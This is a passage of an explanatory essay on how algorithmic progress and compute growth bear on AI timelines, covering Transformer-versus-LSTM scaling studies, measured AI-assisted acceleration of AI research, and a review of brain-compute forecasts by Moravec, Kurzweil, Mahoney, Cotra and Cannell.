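Each tenfold increase in computation therefore multiplies the Transformer's advantage by 10^0.28, or about 1.9. The team found that the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach a fairly high error and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. They estimated that the advantage was about 77-fold at the amounts of computation developers used in 2017.

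A Transformer with four of its parts changed back to older versions had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern Transformer's. Those four improvements therefore save about the same proportion of computation at any scale.

The team identified one other gain that depends on scale, which comes from better dividing the training computation between a bigger model and more data. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any increase in computation for a bigger model. With 100 times the computation, their rule makes the model about 29 times bigger and uses only 3.5 times as much data. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow equally, which in this example means tenfold each. They trained a model called Chinchilla this way. Later researchers traced the earlier mistake partly to the small size of the models Kaplan's group tested.

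Gundlach's team extended these results to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the typical training compute of notable models in 2023:

| Change | Reduction in computation |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early Transformer | 352 times |
| From Kaplan's rule to Hoffmann's | 3.7 times |
| Improvements that save the same proportion at any scale | 2.6 times |
| All together | about 3,360 times |

A 3,360-fold gain equals 11.7 halvings of the computing needed, and the two changes that depend on scale account for 10.4 of them. The gain averages 2.1 times per year, somewhat below Ho's figure. Ho's 22,000-fold gain is 6.5 times larger, and the difference might come from better data, many small inventions, or errors in the extrapolation.

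The extrapolation is the weakest part of the study. The team's largest experiments used less than a thousandth of the computation of the 2023 models. If the difference between the two exponents were 25 percent larger or smaller, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even if the curves still matched the experiments at 10^16 operations. Researchers have also spent years learning to train large Transformers and put much less effort into LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap.

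Better data could explain part of the gain without any change in network design. Ho points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, came out almost six years apart. A tenfold gain each year would imply a millionfold gain in efficiency over that time, yet their designs are fairly similar. Developers now filter their training text carefully and use other models to write some of it. Ho thinks data and scale both played a large part, but is not sure that they explain the whole gain. Models had also improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and better data explains that more easily than gains that need bigger machines do.

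### Why insight and hardware are hard to separate

Most of the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM appeared only as developers used more computation. If they had kept training models as small as those in Gundlach's experiments, the Transformer would have cut the computation they needed by a factor of roughly 8 to 30. Scaling up LSTMs instead would have taken hundreds of times more computation to match the Transformer's results. The gain depended on the new algorithm and the added computation together, so it can't be divided between them.

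Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains how one invention can look like a steady stream of them if its advantage grows with scale. Suppose a company invents nothing new but trains a bigger mixture-of-experts Transformer each year. Its efficiency rises by about 63 percent per year relative to an LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary Transformer.

The large savings are also partly hypothetical. Nobody trained an LSTM with 10^22 operations, so the 352-fold saving is relative to a training run that never happened. The gain was much smaller for people with small computers. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms improved by perhaps 20 times at 10^16 training operations, which is less than hardware improved in a decade. A 22,000-fold gain is therefore poor evidence that a clever programmer could now build human-level AI on a small machine.

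### Do new methods come from large experiments?

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods that use more computation eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. Researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision tried to build their own understanding of the problem into their systems. This helped at first, but systems based on large-scale search and learning overtook them as computers became faster. Sutton's argument is about what researchers should build into their systems, so it leaves room for much better general learning methods, such as the Transformer.

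Finding such a method may itself take a lot of computing. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good in small experiments and fail in large ones. Other ideas can fail in small models but work in large ones, so researchers limited to small machines could miss them. Ho suggests, for example, that training GPT-2 to reason would probably have been a waste of time, although such training works well with much larger models.

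Some improvements do come from small experiments. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* gives the example of Muon, a way of adjusting weights that came out of a public effort to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Muon cut the training time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, or 21 percent. It would take ten independent improvements of this size to reduce training time tenfold.

A related question is whether extra researchers could make up for a shortage of computing. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

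**speed of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45**

Research compute is the computing power available for experiments. With ten times as much labour and the same research compute, progress speeds up by a factor of 10^0.55, or about 3.5. With ten times as much of both, it speeds up tenfold. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) leaves labour out of its model, so extra researchers make no difference unless they also have more computing power. It makes this assumption partly because doing so simplifies the mathematics.

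Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) tried to measure whether researchers could replace computing power, using ten years of data from four AI companies. One version of their analysis suggested that they could. Another, which allowed for the growing size of the experiments needed to test leading models, suggested that they couldn't. Later that year, Ho and Whitfill wrote for Epoch AI that the debate rested on weaker data and assumptions than most people realised.

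### Could a brain-like method need much less?

Byrnes expects a larger change than any in these studies. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he returns to the idea that the cortex learns by a method nobody has yet discovered, and argues that this method is fairly simple and very powerful. People use it to learn languages, invent sciences and run companies, although evolution didn't prepare them specifically for any of these. In his view, language models work differently, so the computing they need is weak evidence of how much the cortex's method would need. He thinks a machine using that method could train with alarmingly little computing power.

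Byrnes's earlier figure of 10^14 FLOP/s for running such a system shows how large the saving could be. Thirty years of learning at that speed would take:

**10^14 × 10^9 seconds = 10^23 operations**

Training GPT-6 Astra took about 9,400 times as many operations. One rack of Rubin chips could perform 10^23 operations in about 22 hours at its top 8-bit speed.

The best evidence for Byrnes's view is how little language people need to become skilled workers. Sutton's lesson does not count against it, because a brain-like learning method would be general and could take advantage of more computing power. Gundlach and colleagues found that a single design change produced most of the progress they could account for, so another large jump would be consistent with past progress.

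But nobody has built a system that learns in the way Byrnes describes. His estimate of the savings depends on his low figure for the brain's computing power, and on the assumption that human learning needs little of the preparation evolution provided. Some of the Transformer's advantages appear only in very large networks. If the same is true of the cortex's method, researchers might test it on a small scale and reject it. Byrnes expected human-level AI to require something other than language models, and their success at research-level mathematics since then has weakened that part of his case. A method that needs less computing could still exist even if language models reach human level first.

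### What happens when AI does the research?

If AI systems can do research, they could speed up the search for better algorithms. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying this at Anthropic between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR examined internal test results, computing and staffing data, and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

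METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Different ways of analysing the tests gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of it to help from AI.

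Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster.

Tadepalli disputes the 80 percent. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments, which is separate from the training compute that METR ruled out. If labour and research compute grow in the same proportion, labour accounts for 55 percent of the speed-up under Greenblatt's formula. AI supplies only part of that labour, so Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the speed-up is below half.

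OpenAI's figures are similarly ambiguous. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that the number of experiments per active researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August. OpenAI said the rise coincided with wider use of Codex, its coding agent, and with more available computing power.

Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that a doubling of speed already rules out the strongest claims about computing shortages, because extra labour clearly helped. He thinks shortages could still slow progress later. The result also doesn't show what would happen if training runs stopped growing, since future methods might need larger scale to work well.

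Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), by contrast, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI had begun to automate parts of it. Argon scored above the company's long-term trend, which Decrypt reported that Google attributed to greater computing power and organisational investment. But The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind, in an interview published on 29 November, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains. Google may have changed its assessment as newer models arrived, or Kavukcuoglu may have been describing help with parts of the work.

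Helping with research is easier than inventing a new method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tested whether AI agents could invent one. The researchers chose a recent human-designed technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes, then asked agents that had never seen it to find an equally good one. The agents ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, but the best achieved only 15 percent of the human technique's improvement. The test covered a single technique, and models have improved since, so the result is weak evidence of what the newest models can do.

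AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* likewise finds that agents lack creativity and judgement in open-ended projects. METR's result is compatible with this, because AI can speed up a company's progress by writing code and running experiments while people still supply most of the new ideas. Much of the gain would then depend on having enough computing power for the extra experiments.

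Even inventive AI researchers might not speed up progress in proportion to their numbers. In a July 2026 report listed by Epoch AI, the economist Phil Trammell argues that the difficulty of dividing up a project and recombining the results could hold back millions of them. Ho has suggested studying the role of hardware more directly, by limiting researchers' computing power and seeing how much their progress slows.

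## What have forecasts based on the brain's computing power predicted?

Since at least 1988, forecasters have used the brain's computing power to predict when human-level AI will arrive. Most of their dates fall between the 2020s and about 2050. Their estimates of the brain's computing power differ by a factor of about a thousand, but the dates depend at least as much on how fast they expected computing to get cheaper and whether they counted the computation needed for training.

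### From a hardware estimate to a date

To turn a hardware estimate into a date, a forecaster needs today's cost of the required computing, the rate at which that cost falls, and the most that a buyer would pay. If the cost halves at a steady rate, then:

**years to wait = halving time × log2(cost today ÷ budget)**

A machine that costs a thousand times too much becomes affordable after its price halves about ten times, because 2^10 is 1,024. Some forecasters also allow for better software. If hardware prices halve every two years and better algorithms halve the computing required every two years, the total cost halves every year, so the wait is half as long.

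In his April 2008 message, Mahoney took the budget to be a human wage. He put the world average at $10,000 a year, growing by 3 to 4 percent annually, and assumed that the cost of computing would keep halving every 1.5 to 2 years. He gave two forecasts:

- If his guess of 10^12 bits and 10^13 operations per second was right, human-level AI was at least 10 to 15 years away. That means 2018 to 2023 at the earliest.
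- If there are no shortcuts to simulating the brain, it was 30 years away, or about 2038.

Simulating the brain needs a thousand times as much memory and speed as the lower guess, so the price of hardware must halve ten more times. That adds 15 to 20 years to the 10 to 15 needed for the smaller machine, and Mahoney's estimate of 30 years is in the middle of the resulting range of 25 to 35. He didn't give a price for the hardware of 2008, but his earlier dates require about seven halvings. The smaller machine must therefore have cost roughly 100 to 180 times the average wage, or $1 million to $2 million a year.

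A thousandfold error in the estimate of computing required moves the predicted date by 15 to 20 years, and a tenfold error by five to seven. Wage growth over 30 years would at most roughly triple the budget, which would bring the date forward by only two or three years.

The list member who replied to Mahoney thought that Moore's law had already broken down, but that new chip designs could make up for it. He expected that, with adequate funding, he could bring AI to market within a couple of years for about the price of a PC, but this didn't happen.

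### Moravec's dates and Kurzweil's

Moravec made his first forecast in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. According to Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), he spent months in libraries estimating how much computation a dollar had bought over the previous century, from clerks with pen and paper to silicon chips. He plotted this against the brain's computing power, which he fixed at 10^13 operations per second. The two lines crossed about 40 years later, around 2028.

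People still disagree about what Moravec predicted. In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, wrote an imaginary conversation in which Moravec forecasts human-level AI for about 2010. In the book, Moravec expected $10 million supercomputers to reach 10^13 operations per second before 2010, and $1,000 personal computers to do so by 2030. Several of Yudkowsky's readers objected that the first date applied only to supercomputers. They pointed out that Moravec wrote of "human equivalence in 40 years" and of robots working alongside people in half a century. *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (2026) puts his forecast for human-level AI at roughly 2040.

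Moravec's 1998 paper supports these readers. By then he had raised his figure for the brain to 10^14, and he expected the largest supercomputers to pass it within a decade. But those machines would cost tens of millions of dollars and scientists needed them for physical simulations, so he thought it unlikely that anyone would use one to do what any person can do. He argued that human-like machines would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s.

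Moravec's date depended heavily on how fast prices fell. The best supercomputers of 1998 performed a few million MIPS. If one of them gave 3 million MIPS for $20 million, the price per MIPS would have to fall about 670,000-fold to reach 100 million MIPS for $1,000, which takes about 19 halvings. He reported that computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s. At those three rates, the $1,000 machine would arrive in 2037, 2027 or 2017.

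In 2001 Kurzweil predicted that in 2023 a $1,000 computer would match the brain, at 2 × 10^16 operations per second. He gave 2029 as the date for human-level AI. By 2049, he expected $1,000 to buy ten billion times the brain's computing power, which requires 33 doublings in 26 years, or one about every nine months.

Moravec's price forecast was much more accurate than Kurzweil's. The RTX 4090 graphics card of 2022 performs about 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s and cost about $1,600, so $1,000 bought about 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s. That was five times Moravec's 1988 target, eight years early, and half his 1998 target. It was 1/400 of what Kurzweil expected for 2023. If the price of computing halves every 1.5 to 2 years, closing that gap takes 13 to 17 years. The card is faster when it uses less precise numbers, but not by enough to close the gap.

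### Cotra's biological anchors

Moravec, Kurzweil and Mahoney based their dates on the computing power needed to run a human-level system. In a 2020 draft report, Cotra instead estimated the computing power needed to train one. She used several biological quantities, which she called anchors, as guesses at the training compute that transformative AI would need.

The simplest is the lifetime anchor, which counts the operations a brain performs in 30 years of learning. At 10^15 FLOP/s, the total is 10^24. Cotra estimated that this much computing cost only about $10 million in 2019. She multiplied the total by about 1,000 because she expected machines to be less efficient than brains, and still gave this anchor a weight of only 5 percent.

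Byrnes quotes her main reasons in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*. One was that many companies could already have afforded such a training run, which would cost perhaps $30 million to $1 billion, but none had produced transformative AI. Byrnes replied that a company can't run an algorithm that nobody has discovered. This reply works if human-level AI needs a new kind of learning algorithm, but not if larger versions of existing networks are enough.

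At the other extreme, the evolution anchor counts the computation performed by the nervous systems of all animals since the first neurons. Cotra estimated the total at about 10^41 operations, though Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives 10^45. Nematodes, a group of mostly tiny worms, performed more than 90 percent of this computation.

Most of her forecast rested on anchors between these two. They assume that developers train a brain-sized neural network using methods like today's:

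**training operations = operations per second of experience × number of examples × seconds of experience per example**

The last term is the horizon, which is how long the system has to act before its trainers can tell how well it did. With 10^16 operations per second, 10^13 examples and a ten-second horizon, the total is 10^30 operations. Making the horizon a thousand times longer, or about three hours, raises the total to 10^33, and lengthening it by another factor of a thousand raises it to 10^36.

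Cotra then estimated how fast computing prices would fall, how much companies would spend, and how quickly algorithms would improve. Combining the anchors gave her a median date of about 2050 and a 15 percent chance by 2036. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved the median to about 2040 and gave a 15 percent chance by 2030, 35 percent by 2036 and 60 percent by 2050. Her main reasons were that AI had progressed surprisingly fast, that training with short horizons might be enough, and that AI could transform the world with less capability than she had first assumed.

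### One wrong growth rate

In February 2026, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, reviewed Cotra's 2020 forecast, using John Crox's comparison of its assumptions with Epoch AI's data. Cotra had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold a year.

About three quarters of the shortfall, on a logarithmic scale, came from algorithms improving faster than Cotra had assumed. Her figure was about 30 percent a year, and Epoch AI's was 200 percent, or a factor of three. The rest came from training compute, which grew faster than she had expected, partly because she had left out the trend towards longer training runs.

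Cotra's main source for algorithmic progress was Hernandez and Brown's study of image recognition, which implies that the computing power needed for the same performance falls by a factor of 1.7 per year. She assumed slower progress in her forecast because researchers can aim directly at a narrow image test but not at a transformative system that nobody has built. She said she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

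Astral Codex Ten describes the distance that computing had to cover as about twelve orders of magnitude, a factor of 10^12. With steady growth from 2020, the effect of the error is easy to calculate:

**at 3.6-fold per year: 12 ÷ log10(3.6) = 22 years, or 2042**

**at 10.7-fold per year: 12 ÷ log10(10.7) = 12 years, or 2032**

More detailed models give similar dates. Tom Davidson's 2023 version, which added the effect of AI speeding up its own development, had a median of 2043. Crox got 2030 after putting in Epoch AI's numbers.

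But the corrected date is also uncertain, because researchers don't agree on how fast algorithms improve. If training compute grows 3.6-fold per year, Gundlach's low estimate of 1.6-fold algorithmic progress gives 2036, and Ho's guess of tenfold gives 2028.

### Does the brain constrain a different design?

In 2021, Yudkowsky objected to any forecast based on the brain's computing power. He argued that brains and machines use computation so differently that the amount a brain uses is no guide to how much a machine will need. He made an analogy with energy use. The brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody would forecast that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts.

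In Yudkowsky's view, when human-level AI arrives depends on three things: how much computing is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much computing AI needs at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot only the first. He was confident that a skilled enough designer could build a mind as capable as a person's with fewer operations per second than the brain uses, but he didn't think this helped predict when human-level AI would arrive.

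He also criticized Cotra's assumption that better algorithms halve the computing required every two to three years. At that rate, developers could have matched GPT-2, a 2019 Transformer, with pre-2017 methods and about twice the computing. He thought this was plainly false, and later evidence supports him. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that, at the scale developers used in 2017, an LSTM would have needed about 77 times as much computing as a Transformer.

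Holden Karnofsky defended Cotra's method in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful for setting limits on the date. Yudkowsky rejected even this use, arguing that a brain-sized network might not work at all, however much computing power it had.

Other defenders asked what method had done better. They argued that computing had grown by many orders of magnitude while the number of researchers had grown by only a few, so forecasters should focus mostly on hardware. One of them used chess to compare hardware with software. Modern software could have won the 1995 computer chess championship with about a fiftieth of the computing. With modern hardware, the same win would have cost far less than a thousandth as much. However, the old software couldn't have reached the standard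 of 2015 on any realistic amount of hardware. Hardware therefore looks more important for reaching the 1995 standard, but software looks more important for reaching the 2015 standard.

Yudkowsky had called the estimate both uninformative and predictably too high, but he conceded to his imagined opponents that these claims are hard to combine. He settled on saying that the method provides very little information about the date, and that, for other reasons, he expected AI sooner than Cotra did.

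The argument resumed in 2026, when Alexander wrote that no new approach had overturned the trends Cotra relied on. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that a new approach had done so, because models now improve by reasoning for longer before they answer. It cites an estimate that GPT-5 took only about 2.5 times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had typically taken about 100 times as much as the one before. A reader replied that longer reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person. That objection is less convincing now that GPT-6 Astra does engineering work for under $6 an hour.

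According to the same essay, rough estimates like Cotra's can work when their errors partly cancel. If a forecaster multiplies five guesses, each wrong by a factor of two in a random direction, the result is typically wrong by less than a factor of five. The method fails if one of the guesses has no connection to the answer, and the essay gives the computation in nematodes as an example. Alexander noted that removing the highest and lowest anchors hardly changes the date because they roughly cancel out, which supports her date more than her decision to include them.

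Yudkowsky made some poor predictions in the same piece. He suspected that making networks like GPT-3 larger would not make them much better, and he doubted that mixture-of-experts models would lead to progress. Developers have since built much better models of this general kind, with reinforcement learning added, and many use mixtures of experts.

### Cannell's model

In 2022 Cannell proposed a simpler model than Cotra's. He argued that the ability of a well-designed system, whether a brain or an artificial network, depends mainly on the total computation it uses while learning:

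**total = operations per step × number of steps**

To test this, he ranked brains and artificial networks by their totals and checked whether the order matched their abilities. Some of his estimates are:

| System | Total operations while learning |
|---|---|
| Roundworm | 10^11 |
| Honey bee | 10^17 |
| AlexNet (image recognition) | 5 × 10^17 |
| Cat | 2 × 10^21 |
| Raven | 2 × 10^22 |
| VPT (plays the video game Minecraft) | 5 × 10^22 |
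| GPT-3 | 3 × 10^23 |
| Human, to age 30 | 10^25 |

He didn't multiply the human total by 1,000 for inefficiency, and he rejected the idea of a horizon. On his figures, a method like Cotra's would have implied that AI was nowhere near human-level vision, but he thought AI was already approaching it. He projected the growth of training compute forward, allowing for a slowdown in chip progress, and found that leading systems would pass the human total between 2026 and 2032. He gave a 75 percent chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2032. New algorithms might be necessary, but he expected researchers to find them once they had enough computing power to test their ideas.

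The ranking is the weak part, because there is no agreed way to compare a cat with a program that plays Minecraft. Cannell first wrote that VPT played as well as skilled people, but withdrew the claim after the researcher Rohin Shah disputed it. Shah also rated VPT well below a cat. With so few systems and such loose comparisons, many other measures that grow over time might have fitted equally well.

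GPT-4, released in 2023, is a better test. It took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, twice Cannell's human total, and could not do most skilled work unaided. Cannell allowed for an error of about a factor of ten, which could explain GPT-4's shortfall but not GPT-6 Astra's. Astra took 94 times the human total to train and still can't do all the work that people are paid for. Either the threshold is higher than Cannell thought, or AI also needs something that more computing power doesn't provide.

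### The record at the end of 2026

| Forecast | Computing required | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 per second for $1,000 | About 2028 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 per second for $1,000 | 2020s, for the hardware |
| Kurzweil | 2 × 10^16 per second for $1,000 | 2023 for the hardware, 2029 for AI |
| Mahoney, lower guess | 10^13 per second | 2018 to 2023 at the earliest |
| Mahoney, no shortcuts | 10^16 per second | About 2038 |
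| Cotra, 2020 | 10^24 to 10^41 in total | Median about 2050 |
| Cotra, 2022 | The same method, with new inputs | Median about 2040 |
| Cannell | 10^25 in total | 75 percent chance by 2032 |

AI systems now do much, but not all, of the work that people are paid to do. The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that systems like GPT-6 can't automate all white-collar work because they lack some basic learning abilities, but he expects superintelligence by 2030.

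Other forecasters also disagree about when human-level AI will arrive. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Kokotajlo puts the chance that AI will outperform any human expert before 2029 at over 50 percent, while researcher Ege Erdil puts it at around 20 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *Import AI 477* (2026) that the early stages of the singularity have begun, though he helps run a company that sells AI.

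On these views, the dates around 2030 are plausible, and 2038 or 2040 is still possible. Cotra's original median of 2050 now looks too late. If Moravec had meant 2010, he would have been wrong by at least 16 years.

Recent short-range forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions covering 18 months. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

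The largest misses were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-produced solution to one in September 2026. Todd had expected a score of 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and AI reached 94 percent by September. He says he was wrong partly because he wasn't sure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. Cotra's largest error was also to assume too low a growth rate.

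Some forecasts were too slow, but others were close or too fast. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median predictions for 2025 were close on most tests. On FrontierMath, for example, forecasters expected 40 percent and AI scored 40.7 percent. The scenario *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that AI had progressed at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75 percent.

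### Right dates and wrong reasons

Moravec may be right about the date, but he was partly wrong about how AI would develop. According to Huxiu, he said in 2026 that AI was broadly on the path he had predicted, but that he had expected it to consist of modules that people programmed for particular abilities. He hadn't expected neural networks to learn those abilities from data, or to pass the Turing test so soon. He also thought that AI would develop from perception and movement, whereas present systems are far better at mathematics than at housework. Erdil doesn't expect AI-controlled robots to be able to fold laundry at roughly human speed until 2027.

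Moravec's economic argument has held up less well than his price forecast. He thought human-level AI had to wait for $1,000 machines because nobody would tie up a supercomputer to produce one artificial worker. Yet companies now train AI on far more expensive machines, because they can copy the result as often as they like. In the same 1998 paper, Moravec imagined supercomputers at a factory learning from large sets of examples, with the results copied into many cheaper robots, but he didn't take this into account when he estimated when human-level AI would arrive.

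AI already meets Mahoney's price test for some work. His $10,000 wage, growing at 3 to 4 percent a year, would be $17,000 to $20,000 in 2026. At $6 an hour, 2,000 hours of GPT-6 Astra cost $12,000, although an hour of its work may not replace exactly an hour of a person's. Like Moravec, Mahoney left out the cost of training, so meeting the price test doesn't confirm his hardware figures.

Cotra, by contrast, predicted too late a date because she underestimated how fast effective compute would grow, but she correctly expected progress to come from much larger training runs. Her short-horizon anchor of 10^30 operations may have been a good guess. GPT-6 Astra took about 9.4 × 10^26 operations to train. With 2020 methods, the same result would have taken about 7 × 10^29 operations if algorithms have improved threefold per year since then, but only 1.6 × 10^28 if they have improved 1.6-fold per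 year.

The date when human-level AI arrives won't show which estimate of the brain's computing power was right. When effective compute grows 10.7-fold per year, a thousandfold error in the computing required moves the date by less than three years. Cannell's 10^25 and Cotra's 10^30 differ by a factor of 100,000, but at that rate the dates they imply are less than five years apart.
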